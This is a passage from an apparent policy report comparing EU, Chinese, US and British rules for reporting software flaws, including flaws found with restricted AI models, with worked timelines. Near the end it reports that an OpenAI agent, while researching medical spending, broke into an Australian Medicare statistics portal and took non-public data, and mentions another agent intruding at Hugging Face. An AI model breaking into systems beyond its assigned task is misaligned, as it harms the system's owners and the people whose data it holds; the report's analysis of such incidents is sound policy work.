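| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of learning of the exploitation | Within 72 hours of learning of the incident |
| Final report | Within 14 days after a patch or other remedy is available | Within one month after the fuller notification |

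Suppose the supplier of the hospital's booking system learns at 9 am on Monday that criminals have used the missing length check to break into a clinic. The supplier must send an early warning by 9 am on Tuesday. By 9 am on Thursday it must describe the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and any steps users can take. It must also tell affected users, and if it is too slow, the authorities can tell them instead.

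Article 14 sets no deadline for patching a flaw. A software maker's final report is due only after it has a fix, so it could take months to fix the flaw without missing a reporting deadline. Google's Project Zero, by contrast, gives software makers seven days to fix an exploited flaw before it publishes the details.

The volunteer who maintains the hospital's free software library normally has no duty to report, because they don't sell a product. From December 2027 the duty will extend to "open-source software stewards", which are organisations, such as foundations, that support free software intended for commercial use.

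A company that breaks the reporting rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Countries cannot fine small companies for missing the 24-hour deadline, or fine open-source stewards at all.

### Who receives the report

Makers file reports on the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. ENISA and one national computer security incident response team normally see each report at the same time. The maker must choose the team in the country where it makes most of its product security decisions. Mondaq's *It's LIVE* (2026) suggests that these decisions will usually be made at an engineering site rather than a headquarters, but notes that officials had not published a list of factors for deciding which country applies. A maker that picks the wrong country may have to file again.

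The national team forwards the report to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. It also gives the bodies that enforce EU product rules the information they need.

In exceptional circumstances, the team that first receives a report can delay forwarding it, for example because the maker expects to release a patch soon. The team must immediately tell ENISA why it is waiting and when it plans to share the report.

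The maker can also ask that ENISA not receive some details. It must claim that attackers are known to have used the flaw in only one country, that sharing would probably reveal information against that country's essential interests, or that sharing would create an imminent and serious security risk. ENISA then receives only general information about the product and the exploit, along with notice that the maker has raised security grounds. If ENISA suspects a risk to the whole EU market, it must recommend wider sharing, but the national team decides whether to do so.

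One country's interest in secrecy could therefore delay a warning to security teams in the other 26 member states. The maker must still inform affected users, which limits the harm from a delay. By September 2028 the Commission must report on how these delays have affected the system.

### The platform since September

ENISA published the list of national teams only a week before the duty began. Three days later, it still had not published the platform's address, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA Published the List of Coordinating CSIRTs for All 27 Member States* (2026). The platform opened on time but only in English. Companies cannot connect their own systems to it, so staff must type each report into a web form, as Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) explains.

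ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October, gives the same deadlines as the 2024 regulation but describes a fault in the reporting platform's timer. The timer sets the deadline for the second report 48 hours after the maker sends its early warning, instead of 72 hours after the maker learns of the attack. If the maker sends the warning after three hours, the platform marks the second report as overdue 21 hours too soon. The fault affects only reminders, and ENISA plans to correct it.

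These are ordinary problems for a new system. It is harder to judge whether the notifications help anyone. ENISA's October guidance doesn't include a count of them, and the agency's first required trend report may not appear until September 2028. ENISA could publish the number of notifications and the average time to a patch much sooner without revealing any flaw.

The results will also depend on what happens after a maker reports. National response teams averaged 54.76 out of 100 in ENISA's 2026 assessment, with large differences between countries, according to InfoCom's *ENISA* (2026). In a separate ENISA survey, 45% of companies that manage IT services for others took more than three months to install critical patches on critical systems (Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026)). Even if the booking system's supplier reported an attack within a day and released a patch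 within a week, the hospital's IT contractor could leave the flaw open for months.

### Flaws that no attacker is known to use

If the hospital's engineer finds the missing length check with Mythos and there is no evidence that an attacker has exploited the flaw, Article 14 does not require anyone to report it, however serious it is. This is still true if the engineer builds a working exploit and tests it with the hospital's permission. The EU's explanation of the law says that flaws found through good-faith testing should not have to be reported.

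The same is true of nearly everything the access programmes have produced. For example, finding the candidate flaws on Anthropic's dashboard created no duty under Article 14. China, by contrast, requires makers to report every flaw they learn of in their products.

The EU has good reasons for its narrower rule. Attackers already know about the flaws that makers must report, so telling officials adds less risk than telling them about flaws nobody has exploited. National teams also could not handle tens of thousands of unconfirmed findings. But the rule gives officials no notice of a serious flaw before attackers exploit it, even when another model is likely to find the flaw within weeks. A company that rarely investigates attacks on its customers will also have less to report, because the rule depends on what the maker knows.

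An AI agent might break into a company unprompted, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. If it used a flaw in a commercial product, the product's maker would have to decide whether a "malicious actor" had exploited the flaw. The safest choice would be to report it.

Anyone may voluntarily report an unexploited flaw to a national team or ENISA, but the platform does not accept such reports yet. ENISA tells people who are not manufacturers to contact a national team directly. This may work better in some countries than in others. Seventeen member states had a national coordinated disclosure policy in 2026, up from seven in 2024.

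### A store of unpatched flaws

In October 2023, while the act was still a draft, dozens of security experts objected to the reporting duty in an open letter. They warned that a collection of unpatched flaws held by governments would attract attackers, and that governments might use the flaws for spying. Katie Moussouris later made a similar point about Gold Eagle.

The EU's system reduces the risk of leaks by sending reports only to the countries where a product is sold. But popular products are sold in every member state, so reports about them go to all 27 national teams. If each team had an independent 1% chance of leaking a particular report, the chance of at least one leak would be about 24%.

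The final law contains several safeguards. Before a patch exists, makers have to give only general information about the flaw, which is much less useful to a thief than a working exploit. ENISA must set up strict security procedures so that details of unpatched flaws reach only those who need them. The power to delay sharing is another safeguard, and the exemption for good-faith research keeps many flaws out of the store. ENISA adds a reported flaw to the EU's public database only after a remedy is available and the maker agrees.

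If someone breaks into the platform, ENISA must notify the national teams and the Commission. Article 16 does not require it to notify the software makers whose reports the intruder saw, although those makers would need to know that their patches had become more urgent.

The experts had also asked lawmakers to forbid governments from using the reports for intelligence or attacks. Articles 14 to 17 limit who receives a report but do not expressly ban these uses. The reports are less valuable to spies because somebody is already exploiting the flaw and the maker is probably working on a patch. Still, a flaw that criminals have used against one clinic in Portugal could work against thousands of other targets until they install the patch.

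### What the AI Act requires of developers

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk", meaning models that could cause large-scale harm. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft.

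The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet these duties. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025. Signatories must examine specified risks, including the risk that a model helps people carry out cyberattacks, and give the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They must also let qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless an exception applies, such as when the developer can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed.

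The code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. If a member of an access programme used a model to exploit a software flaw and shut down a power grid, the software's maker would have to warn ENISA and a national team within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, while the model's developer would have two days to tell the AI Office about the model's role. Each of these bodies might know about only part of the attack unless they shared their reports.

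The Commission has been able to enforce the act against these developers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and if those are not enough, it can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. A developer that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

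This gives the Commission much more legal power than Britain's AI Security Institute, which depends on developers' consent. But a legal right to inspect a model is less useful without enough people who know how to test it. Britain already has an experienced team of testers, while the EU does not expect its new capacity for evaluating models to be ready until 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse*.

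### Whether the laws reach admissions

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of products and what their makers must report, but not whom a developer admits to an access programme.

The AI Act indirectly affects who gets access to a model. The code lists limiting access to vetted users as one way to reduce a model's risks, so Anthropic or OpenAI could cite its access programme as part of its compliance. If the Commission thought that careless vetting left a serious risk, it could ask the developer to tighten access. Its powers are designed to make developers restrict dangerous models, not to make them admit more users. Neither the act nor the code sets rules for which defenders should get a model, or gives a hospital a way to appeal if it is refused access.

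The act also applies only to models that a developer places on the EU market. In April Anthropic's named Glasswing partners were all American, so the company could have argued that Mythos Preview was not yet on that market. That argument became much harder to make in June, when the company reportedly added partners in several western European countries. A developer could avoid EU oversight by keeping a model out of Europe, but European defenders would then lose access to it.

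The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies, rather than regulators, were deciding how to handle these risks. The Commission's new powers partly address his concern by letting it question a developer's precautions. They do much less to help a European organisation that wants to use the model to defend itself.

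### What EU bodies have obtained

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about it. Only the German agency confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model. The AI Office was in contact with Anthropic under the code, but the Commission did not say whether those talks covered Mythos.

Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May, after Commission officials visited San Francisco to negotiate. The two sides still had to settle the terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while the agency used the model, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*. This concern was reasonable because ENISA would soon receive reports of exploited flaws from across the EU. The US directive of 12 June then complicated the talks.

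The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it, so reports in June that the agency already had access appear to have been premature. By September, selected partners had been using the model for three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

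Like Britain's institute, ENISA did not get access to the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then, the Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act had been in force for more than a month, but those powers are for checking compliance and do not entitle ENISA to use a model to search for flaws.

In April Daniel Privitera, founder of the Berlin non-profit KIRA, said that Europe had no plan for securing access to such models. On 7 July the Commission set out the beginnings of one, under which it and ENISA are due to write a "blueprint" for access to advanced AI for cybersecurity by the end of 2026. Mondaq's *EU Commission Publishes Cybersecurity And AI Action Plan* also lists a secure platform for testing such models, due by the same deadline.

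The blueprint will set criteria for EU institutions, national authorities, security companies, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure, according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ παρουσιάζει σχέδιο δράσης για AI και κυβερνοασφάλεια* (2026). A small European water company could then cite a public standard when it applied to Anthropic. But an action plan does not create a legal duty, so a developer could still refuse. Even a willing developer might have to wait for permission from the US government.

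## Rules that let the state learn first: China's two-day duty and equities review

A government that learns of a software flaw before a patch exists can help fix it or use it to break into computers. EU officials mostly receive reports of flaws that attackers are already using. China requires software makers to report flaws whether or not anyone has exploited them. US and British agencies also find flaws themselves, and both governments use an equities review to decide which to disclose.

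### What a maker must report in China

China's industry ministry, internet regulator and police ministry issued the Provisions on the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products in July 2021, and they took effect on 1 September. *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, by Duan and Xie, sets out the duties for makers of hardware and software.

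Suppose a Chinese company makes the hospital's booking system, and on Monday morning one of its engineers discovers the missing length check. The company must start verifying and repairing the flaw immediately. By Wednesday morning it must report the flaw to the industry ministry's online platform. It must also tell the maintainer of the library. If customers need to install an update, the company must tell them how to protect themselves.

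According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese technical standards, the report names the product and the affected version, and describes the flaw's technical characteristics, potential harm and reach. The list doesn't include a working exploit, but a good technical description makes one much easier to write.

A company that broke the 2021 rules risked a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan if it refused to correct the breach or if the breach caused serious harm. This is far below the EU's maximum of €15 million. The amounts may have changed, because China amended the underlying Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, according to JETRO's *中華人民共和国サイバーセキュリティ法* (2026).

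Legal guides differ on whether an organisation that only uses the software must report flaws. In Duan and Xie's summary, a hospital that finds a flaw in its own systems must verify and repair it but has no duty to tell the ministry. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) applies the two-day deadline to network operators as well. If Chambers is right, the ministry could learn of a flaw in a foreign product from any of the product's Chinese customers, even if the maker never reported it.

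The official purpose is defensive. *Provisions for the Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Mok, 2021) summarises the rules as requiring makers to patch flaws promptly and help users protect themselves. SESEC adds that the ministry's database is meant to support technical assessment and efforts to get makers to release fixes. The aim is reasonable, since a ministry that knows about a flaw can press a slow maker to fix it, as Project Zero does with its deadlines.

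### Limits on what finders may say

China encourages independent researchers to report flaws to the state but does not require it. They may not publish a flaw before the maker has dealt with it. A researcher who thinks the public needs an earlier warning must assess the case with the maker and report to the industry and police ministries, which decide on publication. During major national events, publishing any product flaw requires the police ministry's approval.

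Other rules resemble ordinary disclosure customs. Researchers may not exaggerate a flaw's danger, use a flaw for extortion, or release tools made for attacks. When they publish a flaw, they must also publish a way to fix or avoid it.

Researchers may not give unpublished details to any organisation or person abroad except the product's maker. A Chinese engineer could therefore tell a British maintainer about the missing length check, but could not ask CERT/CC in the United States for help if the maintainer did not answer. A maker covered by the Chinese rules must tell the ministry within two days of receiving a private report, so the ministry learns of the flaw even if the researcher tells only the maker.

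Katie Moussouris also warned in The Record's *Chinese government lays out new vulnerability disclosure rules* that if Western bug bounty platforms complied with the reporting duty so they could keep working with Chinese researchers, the ministry would receive reports of flaws in the products of companies with no connection to China. She was more worried that other countries would copy the rule and build their own stores of unpatched flaws.

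### From the industry ministry to the intelligence services

In *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) traced where the reports go, using the regulations, the databases' own rules, procurement documents and lists of member organisations. They could not examine the ministry's platform from inside because it is open only to Chinese nationals with a Chinese telephone number.

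The 2021 rules require the ministry to pass reports to the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, China's national computer emergency team. CNCERT/CC runs an older database and shares its contents with partner organisations. These include a Beijing office of the Ministry of State Security, which is the civilian intelligence service. They also include Topsec, a military contractor that researchers have connected to the hacking of the US health insurer Anthem, and a research centre at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that studies both attack and defence.

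In an interview with The Record, Cary compared this to making US companies report flaws to CISA and then telling the CIA and the NSA to "go partner with CISA" on the database.

The documents are good evidence that intelligence bodies have a way to get the reports, but weaker evidence of what they receive. A partner might receive every unpatched flaw in full, or only some of them after a delay. Cary and Del Rosso infer offensive use from the partners' work, arguing that such organisations would be negligent not to give their hackers what they can read. This is plausible, but it rests on motive and opportunity rather than a record of a particular report being used in an attack.

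They also cite Microsoft, which in 2022 saw Chinese state hackers using more zero-days and thought the new rules were a likely cause. They acknowledge that less than a year of data does not establish a trend. The hackers might also have found more flaws themselves, or Microsoft might have become better at detecting attacks that use them.

CNCERT/CC published a few hundred flaws in industrial equipment a year between 2018 and 2020, but only ten in 2022. Cary and Del Rosso suspect that the ministry was not passing reports on to the makers. One unnamed foreign company told them that it reported flaws in its own products to the ministry but received no reports of flaws that others had found in them. One company's account is not enough to confirm their suspicion, and CNCERT/CC was also waiting for patches before publishing, which could explain part of the fall.

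The study's best-known figure, at least 1,955 flaws a year, is for a separate, voluntary scheme run by the Ministry of State Security. The ministry has its own database, which had 151 partner companies in 2023. A top-tier partner had to employ at least 20 vulnerability researchers and submit at least 35 flaws a year, five of them critical. Cary and Del Rosso calculated the partners' total by adding up the minimum for each tier, so it is not a count of actual submissions. The requirements do show that the intelligence service wanted a steady supply. It could also get flaws reported under the 2021 rules through companies that belonged to both schemes, since 48 of 103 companies on the industry ministry's membership lists were also in the intelligence service's scheme.

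The same study gives the strongest argument that China's system is defensive. If Chinese security companies can see the ministry's reports, they can write rules to detect attacks before a patch exists, which Cary and Del Rosso consider a significant advantage over the US system. They could not confirm that the companies have this access, and the same database could serve both defence and offence.

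The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, goes further in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), stating as fact that the intelligence service exploits flaws submitted to the government. It also says the law requires researchers to submit all the flaws they discover, which overstates the 2021 text.

Newer evidence comes from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor whose files appeared online in an apparent leak. According to Insurance Journal (2025), its employees discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days found at the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen of the Atlantic Council concluded that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The chats concern contest entries rather than reports under the 2021 rules, but they are relevant because the police ministry is one of the two bodies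 that receive those reports directly.

### The engineer who told the maintainer first

On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company, told the Apache Software Foundation about a flaw in Log4j, a free library that many programs use to log their activity. The flaw, later called Log4Shell, let attackers take over a very large number of systems. China's industry ministry heard about it from someone else on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*.

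The ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months. Euronews (2021) reported that the ministry would then decide whether to resume the partnership based on the company's internal reforms. Alibaba Cloud said it had not at first realised how severe the flaw was.

Chen had followed the usual standards of coordinated disclosure, and his employer may not have broken the new rules. The South China Morning Post noted that companies must report flaws in their own software, and Log4j belonged to Apache. But the ministry could end a partnership without proving a breach. Other Chinese companies could reasonably conclude that they should tell the ministry early about any serious flaw, even one in somebody else's product.

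### Why the US review became public

In the United States the debate was about flaws that the government itself had found. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained hacking tools from the NSA and published them. In May 2017 criminals used one of these tools in WannaCry, an attack that locked computers around the world and disrupted hospitals in England. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, so slow installation was partly to blame. But the NSA had used the flaw for years while Microsoft's customers could not fix it.

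The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) dates from 2010, and the White House published its charter on 15 November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked the release to concern over the lost tools. Technology experts had been demanding more openness since the leak, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017).

A flaw enters the review if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. Under the charter, a flaw is publicly known once the software's maker is aware of it, even if nobody else is. If an NSA analyst found the missing length check before the library's maintainer knew of it, the flaw would qualify for review.

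| Step | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| The agency submits the flaw and recommends disclosing or keeping it | As soon as practicable |
| The secretariat, run by the NSA, notifies the other agencies | One business day |
| Agencies with an interest agree or object | Five business days |
| Experts try to settle any objection | Seven business days |
| The Equities Review Board decides, by majority vote if it cannot agree | At a monthly meeting, or sooner |
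| If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the maker | Seven business days where possible |

An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy.

The board's ten members are the departments of the Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce, the White House budget office, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the CIA. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department. The health department has no permanent seat, but an agency without one can join a discussion if it shows that a flaw affects its responsibilities. No software maker or independent expert has a vote.

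Members consider how widely people use the product, how easily an attacker could find and exploit the flaw, how much damage would follow, and whether a patch would reach users. They weigh this against the flaw's value for intelligence, police work or military operations, and consider whether the agency could get the same result another way. If people learned that the government had known about the flaw, this could also affect US companies and relations with allies, so members consider that too.

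The charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The board can also choose an intermediate option, such as advising some organisations how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw, or limiting how an agency may use it. If the government keeps a flaw secret, the board must review it every year.

### Flaws that never reach the board

This review does not cover insecure settings or the misuse of a product's normal features, because they do not count as vulnerabilities. Officials can also skip the board for flaws they discover through security research or while responding to an attack, if they intend to disclose them promptly.

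The exception for agreements with outside partners is harder to justify. If a company sells the government a way into a product under a confidentiality agreement, the agreement can prevent disclosure. An agency can also avoid the review by paying for access without buying the technical details. In 2016 the FBI paid outsiders to unlock an iPhone used by an attacker in San Bernardino, California, then said it had nothing to submit because it had not bought those details.

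Officials must write an annual report with at least an unclassified summary, and Congress later required them to report certain totals to its intelligence committees. According to the report for 2023, which became public in early 2025, the government disclosed 39 flaws to makers or the public, ten of which officials had reviewed in earlier years. The report did not give the number of flaws the government had kept, so 39 could be nearly all the flaws reviewed or a small part of them. The ten earlier cases suggest that the government sometimes discloses flaws it had first decided to keep.

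### Britain's review and its inspector

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, published its equities process in November 2018. The process also starts from the position that disclosure is in the national interest. Technical experts from the intelligence agencies consider a flaw first. If they cannot agree to disclose it, the case goes to a board with members from other parts of government. An oversight committee led by the head of the NCSC handles harder cases, and the foreign secretary can make the final decision in exceptional ones.

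The NCSC's job is to protect British systems, so giving its head this role puts a defender in an influential position. But the NCSC is part of GCHQ, which also breaks into foreign systems.

GCHQ asks whether anyone can repair the flaw, how much it needs the flaw for intelligence, and how much harm users would suffer if someone else found it. At least once a year, it reviews the flaws it has kept secret. It exempts from this process flaws in products whose makers no longer support them, and flaws that an allied government has already reviewed and shared. Under the second exemption, a US decision to keep a flaw secret can also keep it secret in Britain.

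The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who inspects the intelligence agencies' use of their powers, oversees the process. The commissioner can examine secret cases, and the American charter does not provide for a comparable outside inspector. However, an inspection after the decision does not give the affected product's maker a chance to argue for disclosure.

### Flaws found with a restricted model

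The US charter's test depends on whether the government knows of a flaw, however it found out. On a plain reading, it covers a zero-day that an NSA analyst finds with Mythos or GPT-6 Astra. The British process also has no exemption for flaws found by AI. But both documents predate models that can produce thousands of candidate flaws, and they leave important questions open.

One open question is when a flaw counts as known. A model might flag 5,000 possible flaws overnight, and an agency might check only the 50 in products its targets use. Neither public text settles whether the other 4,950 count as known. The agency could leave them unchecked and submit none of them, even though the products' makers would want to see many of them. It could also wait to run the model on a product until it needs to break in.

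Even if an agency submitted every flaw, a board that meets monthly could not discuss thousands of them one at a time. It would have to approve them in groups, or let agencies disclose most of them without a vote. Disclosure without a vote would be better for users, provided someone outside the agency checked which flaws it held back.

Annual review also made more sense when flaws took longer to rediscover. If a widely available model can find a flaw, attackers may well find it within the year and use it against the hospital while the board is still keeping it secret.

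The US framework for reviewing models is secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may search for flaws during its 30 days with a model. They also cannot tell whether the access terms protecting the developer's secrets could count as a partner agreement that prevents disclosure.

If a bank reported the missing length check to Gold Eagle, officials would probably tell the maintainer promptly, so the flaw could skip the board. Under the charter, the flaw would count as publicly known once the maintainer knew about it. No public rule bars an intelligence agency from using it in the weeks before hospitals install a patch. The equities review determines whether the government tells the maintainer, but it does not control everything the government does with the flaw afterwards.

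Britain's published process belongs to GCHQ and does not settle what must happen if the AI Security Institute finds a zero-day while testing a model, or if civil servants find one in a commercial product during a hackathon. Either would probably report it to the maker or the NCSC, but a written rule would be better than relying on them to do so.

### What a developer should tell a government

Governments can sometimes justify keeping a software flaw secret. If only a hostile army uses the program, disclosing the flaw protects few other people and may deprive the government of valuable intelligence. Secrecy is much harder to justify when the flaw is in a software library used by hospital systems around the world. AI weakens the case for secrecy further, because rivals with similar models can find the same flaw. Agencies may instead respond by collecting more flaws, since each one will stay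 useful for less time.

Developers can keep officials informed about a model's abilities, users and misuse without giving them details of unpatched flaws. Those details should normally go to the software's maker first, and to the government only for a specific defensive purpose.

Restricting access to a model does not guarantee that the flaws it finds stay hidden from the Chinese government. Apple, Microsoft and Cisco are Glasswing partners that also sell products in China, and Cary and Del Rosso read the Chinese rules as covering companies that do business there. On that reading, a partner that used Mythos to find a flaw in a product it sells in China would have two days to report it to the industry ministry, even though Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using the model. The study found a handful of foreign companies on one list of firms that report flaws, but this does not show that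 any Glasswing partner has reported a finding from Mythos.

Microsoft has changed a sharing scheme for this reason. In August 2025, after Chinese hackers attacked its SharePoint software, it stopped giving example exploit code in advance to security companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government. Those companies would receive a general description instead. Microsoft judged the risk too high, though it had not proved that the reporting duty caused a leak.

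Developers could address the same problem through their contracts when the customer is a government. Anthropic or OpenAI could require an agency to report every confirmed flaw to the product's maker within a fixed period, not to use the flaw in operations before then, and to let an inspector with security clearance check the records. An intelligence agency might refuse these terms, and the US government in particular can pressure a developer. The developer would then have to decide whether to provide the model without them. It could at least tell its other customers which terms the agency had accepted.

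## Accountability and disclosure to governments compared

Most of the schemes publish some criteria, but few let an outsider take a disputed decision to anyone except the body that made it.

| Scheme | Who decides | Published criteria | Who can overrule | Appeal | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Yes, without a promise of approval | The US government, by stopping access to a model | None published; applicants can reapply after seven days | Reduced or withdrawn access |
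| OpenAI's Daybreak | OpenAI | Broad factors | The US government, in the same way | None published | Withdrawn access |
| US review of new models | The NSA's director decides which models qualify | No | The president | None published | None in the order; export controls are separate |
| Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | Each developer decides whether to share a model | No | The US government, reportedly | None | None |
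| CVE catalogue | Numbering authorities | Yes | A root, then the top-level root | Yes, by the same route | Correction or withdrawal of a record |
| Gold Eagle | Officials led by the Treasury | No | Not published | None published | None published |
| Openwall's private lists | The administrator | Yes | Nobody | None, but applicants can reply in public | Removal from the list |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers decide whether a flaw is reportable; national teams decide whether to delay sharing | Yes | National authorities | Courts | Fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
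| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Yes | EU courts | EU courts | Fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China's 2021 rules | Government ministries | Yes | The central government | No special route | Fines, originally up to 500,000 yuan |
| US and British equities reviews | Officials | Yes | The National Security Council; the foreign secretary | None for software makers | None published |

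The schemes differ even more in what a government must learn from them.

| Scheme | What a government must learn, and when | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes | Nothing about flaws that members find; US officials help review Anthropic's top-tier applicants | Entry rules and the companies' own figures |
| US review of new models | A covered model's abilities, up to 30 days before trusted partners get it, if the developer volunteers | Almost nothing about the framework |
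| AISI | A model's abilities before release, if the developer agrees | Some test results |
| CVE catalogue | Nothing before publication | Every published record |
| Gold Eagle | Whatever members choose to report | No results in the launch announcements |
| Openwall's private lists | Nothing before publication | Details within 14 days of a report to the list |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | An actively exploited flaw or a severe incident, within 24 hours | An entry in the EU database, once a remedy exists and the maker agrees |
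| EU AI Act and its code | A report on each model by its release; serious incidents within days | The rules, but not routinely the reports |
| China's 2021 rules | Every flaw that a maker learns of in its products, within two days | Details after the maker has dealt with the flaw |
| US and British equities reviews | Officials already know of the flaw | In the US, a yearly count of disclosed flaws |

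### When the decider makes a mistake

On its troubleshooting page, OpenAI apologises for a technical problem in its verification process that led it to remove access from some individual Daybreak Blue members. It asked them to apply again under its current rules but did not guarantee that they would regain access. Support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it.

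A member of OpenAI's forum reported losing access because of the error after more than a month as an approved user, in the thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). The member said they applied again and failed, and that support staff told them they could not restore the earlier result. Outsiders can't confirm this account or tell whether the second check was right, but the reply matches OpenAI's published rules.

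A software maker that disputes a CVE record can appeal beyond the authority that wrote the record. OpenAI could offer a similar appeal by having a second employee review an applicant's documents, without revealing to impostors how its checks work. Anthropic already lets applicants download a copy of their application, which they could show to an appeal reviewer if Anthropic appointed one.

### One flaw over 25 days

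Suppose a US bank in an access programme finds the missing length check in the file-unpacking library on 1 March 2027, day 0. The flaw is serious, but nobody has exploited it yet. Attackers find it independently and begin exploiting it on 21 March, day 20. The library is part of the hospital's booking system, which its supplier sells in the EU and China.

| Day | What happens | Who now knows | Duty or choice |
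|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The bank finds the flaw | The bank, and the AI developer if its staff review the session | Choice whether to tell anyone |
| 1 | The bank reports it to the maintainer and to Gold Eagle | The maintainer, CERT/CC and US officials | Choice |
| 5 | The maintainer confirms the flaw and privately warns the supplier | The supplier | Choice |
| 7 | The supplier reports to China's industry ministry | That ministry, then the police ministry and the national computer emergency team | Duty |
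| 20 | Attacks begin | The attackers | |
| 21 | The supplier learns of an attack on a clinic | The supplier knows that the flaw is in use | Depends on how well it investigates |
| 22 | The supplier sends an early warning | ENISA and a national response team | Duty |
| 24 | The supplier sends its fuller notification | The same EU bodies | Duty |
| 24 | The maintainer publishes a patch, and the CVE record appears | Everyone | Choice |
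| 25 or later | CISA adds the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities | Federal civilian agencies, which must act on it | CISA's decision, then a duty for agencies |

In this version, the Chinese ministry learns of the flaw 13 days before the attacks begin, and EU officials learn of it two days after. This assumes that the Chinese rules cover foreign companies that sell in China, as Cary and Del Rosso think they do. British and US officials who review models before release know how good each model is at finding flaws, but they learn nothing about this library from that.

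The bank could also block compressed files on its own systems without telling anyone. Anthropic's and OpenAI's help pages set no deadline for members to tell a maintainer about a flaw. The AI developer might have the details in its stored data, but it keeps that data to catch misuse and has little reason to read an ordinary defensive session. Unless someone else finds and reports the flaw, the maintainer and every government would first learn of it through attacks that exploit it. A bank with Chinese operations might have to report sooner because, according to one legal guide, the two-day rule applies to network operators.

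If Anthropic had found the flaw in its own scan, its disclosure policy would, from 2027, require it to publish by day 30 unless the maintainer got an extension. Once Anthropic learned of the attacks on day 21, its target would move to day 28. Members have no such published timetable for the flaws they find with the same model.

If the member were the NSA, the answer would depend on the US equities review. Suppose the agency submits the flaw on day 0 and recommends disclosure. The secretariat tells the other agencies by 2 March, and they have until 9 March to object. If none does, the government should tell the maintainer by 18 March, three days before the attacks. If one agency objects, experts have until 18 March to settle the matter. If they fail, the maintainer might not hear until 29 March, eight days too late to protect the hospital, even if the board votes for disclosure on 18 March.

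### The Medicare portal

Australia's experience of voluntary notice from OpenAI shows how long a company took to tell a government about a flaw that its model had used. The case was an accident in OpenAI's own testing and did not involve an access programme.

On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and text messages to reconstruct what followed.

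OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. The email came 83 days after the breach and 29 days after 12 August. Legal deadlines start when a company learns of the problem, so the 29 days are the fair figure to compare with them.

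| Rule | Time allowed | Latest date if the clock started on 12 August |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, early warning | 24 hours | 13 August |
| China's 2021 rules | Two days | 14 August |
| EU code for AI developers, serious cybersecurity breach | Five days | 17 August |
| OpenAI's actual notice | No deadline | 10 September |

None of these rules applied to the breach. The first two cover product makers, the EU duty had not yet begun, and the portal was an Australian government website. The breach also might not have counted as serious under the EU code, because Services Australia rated its impact as low.

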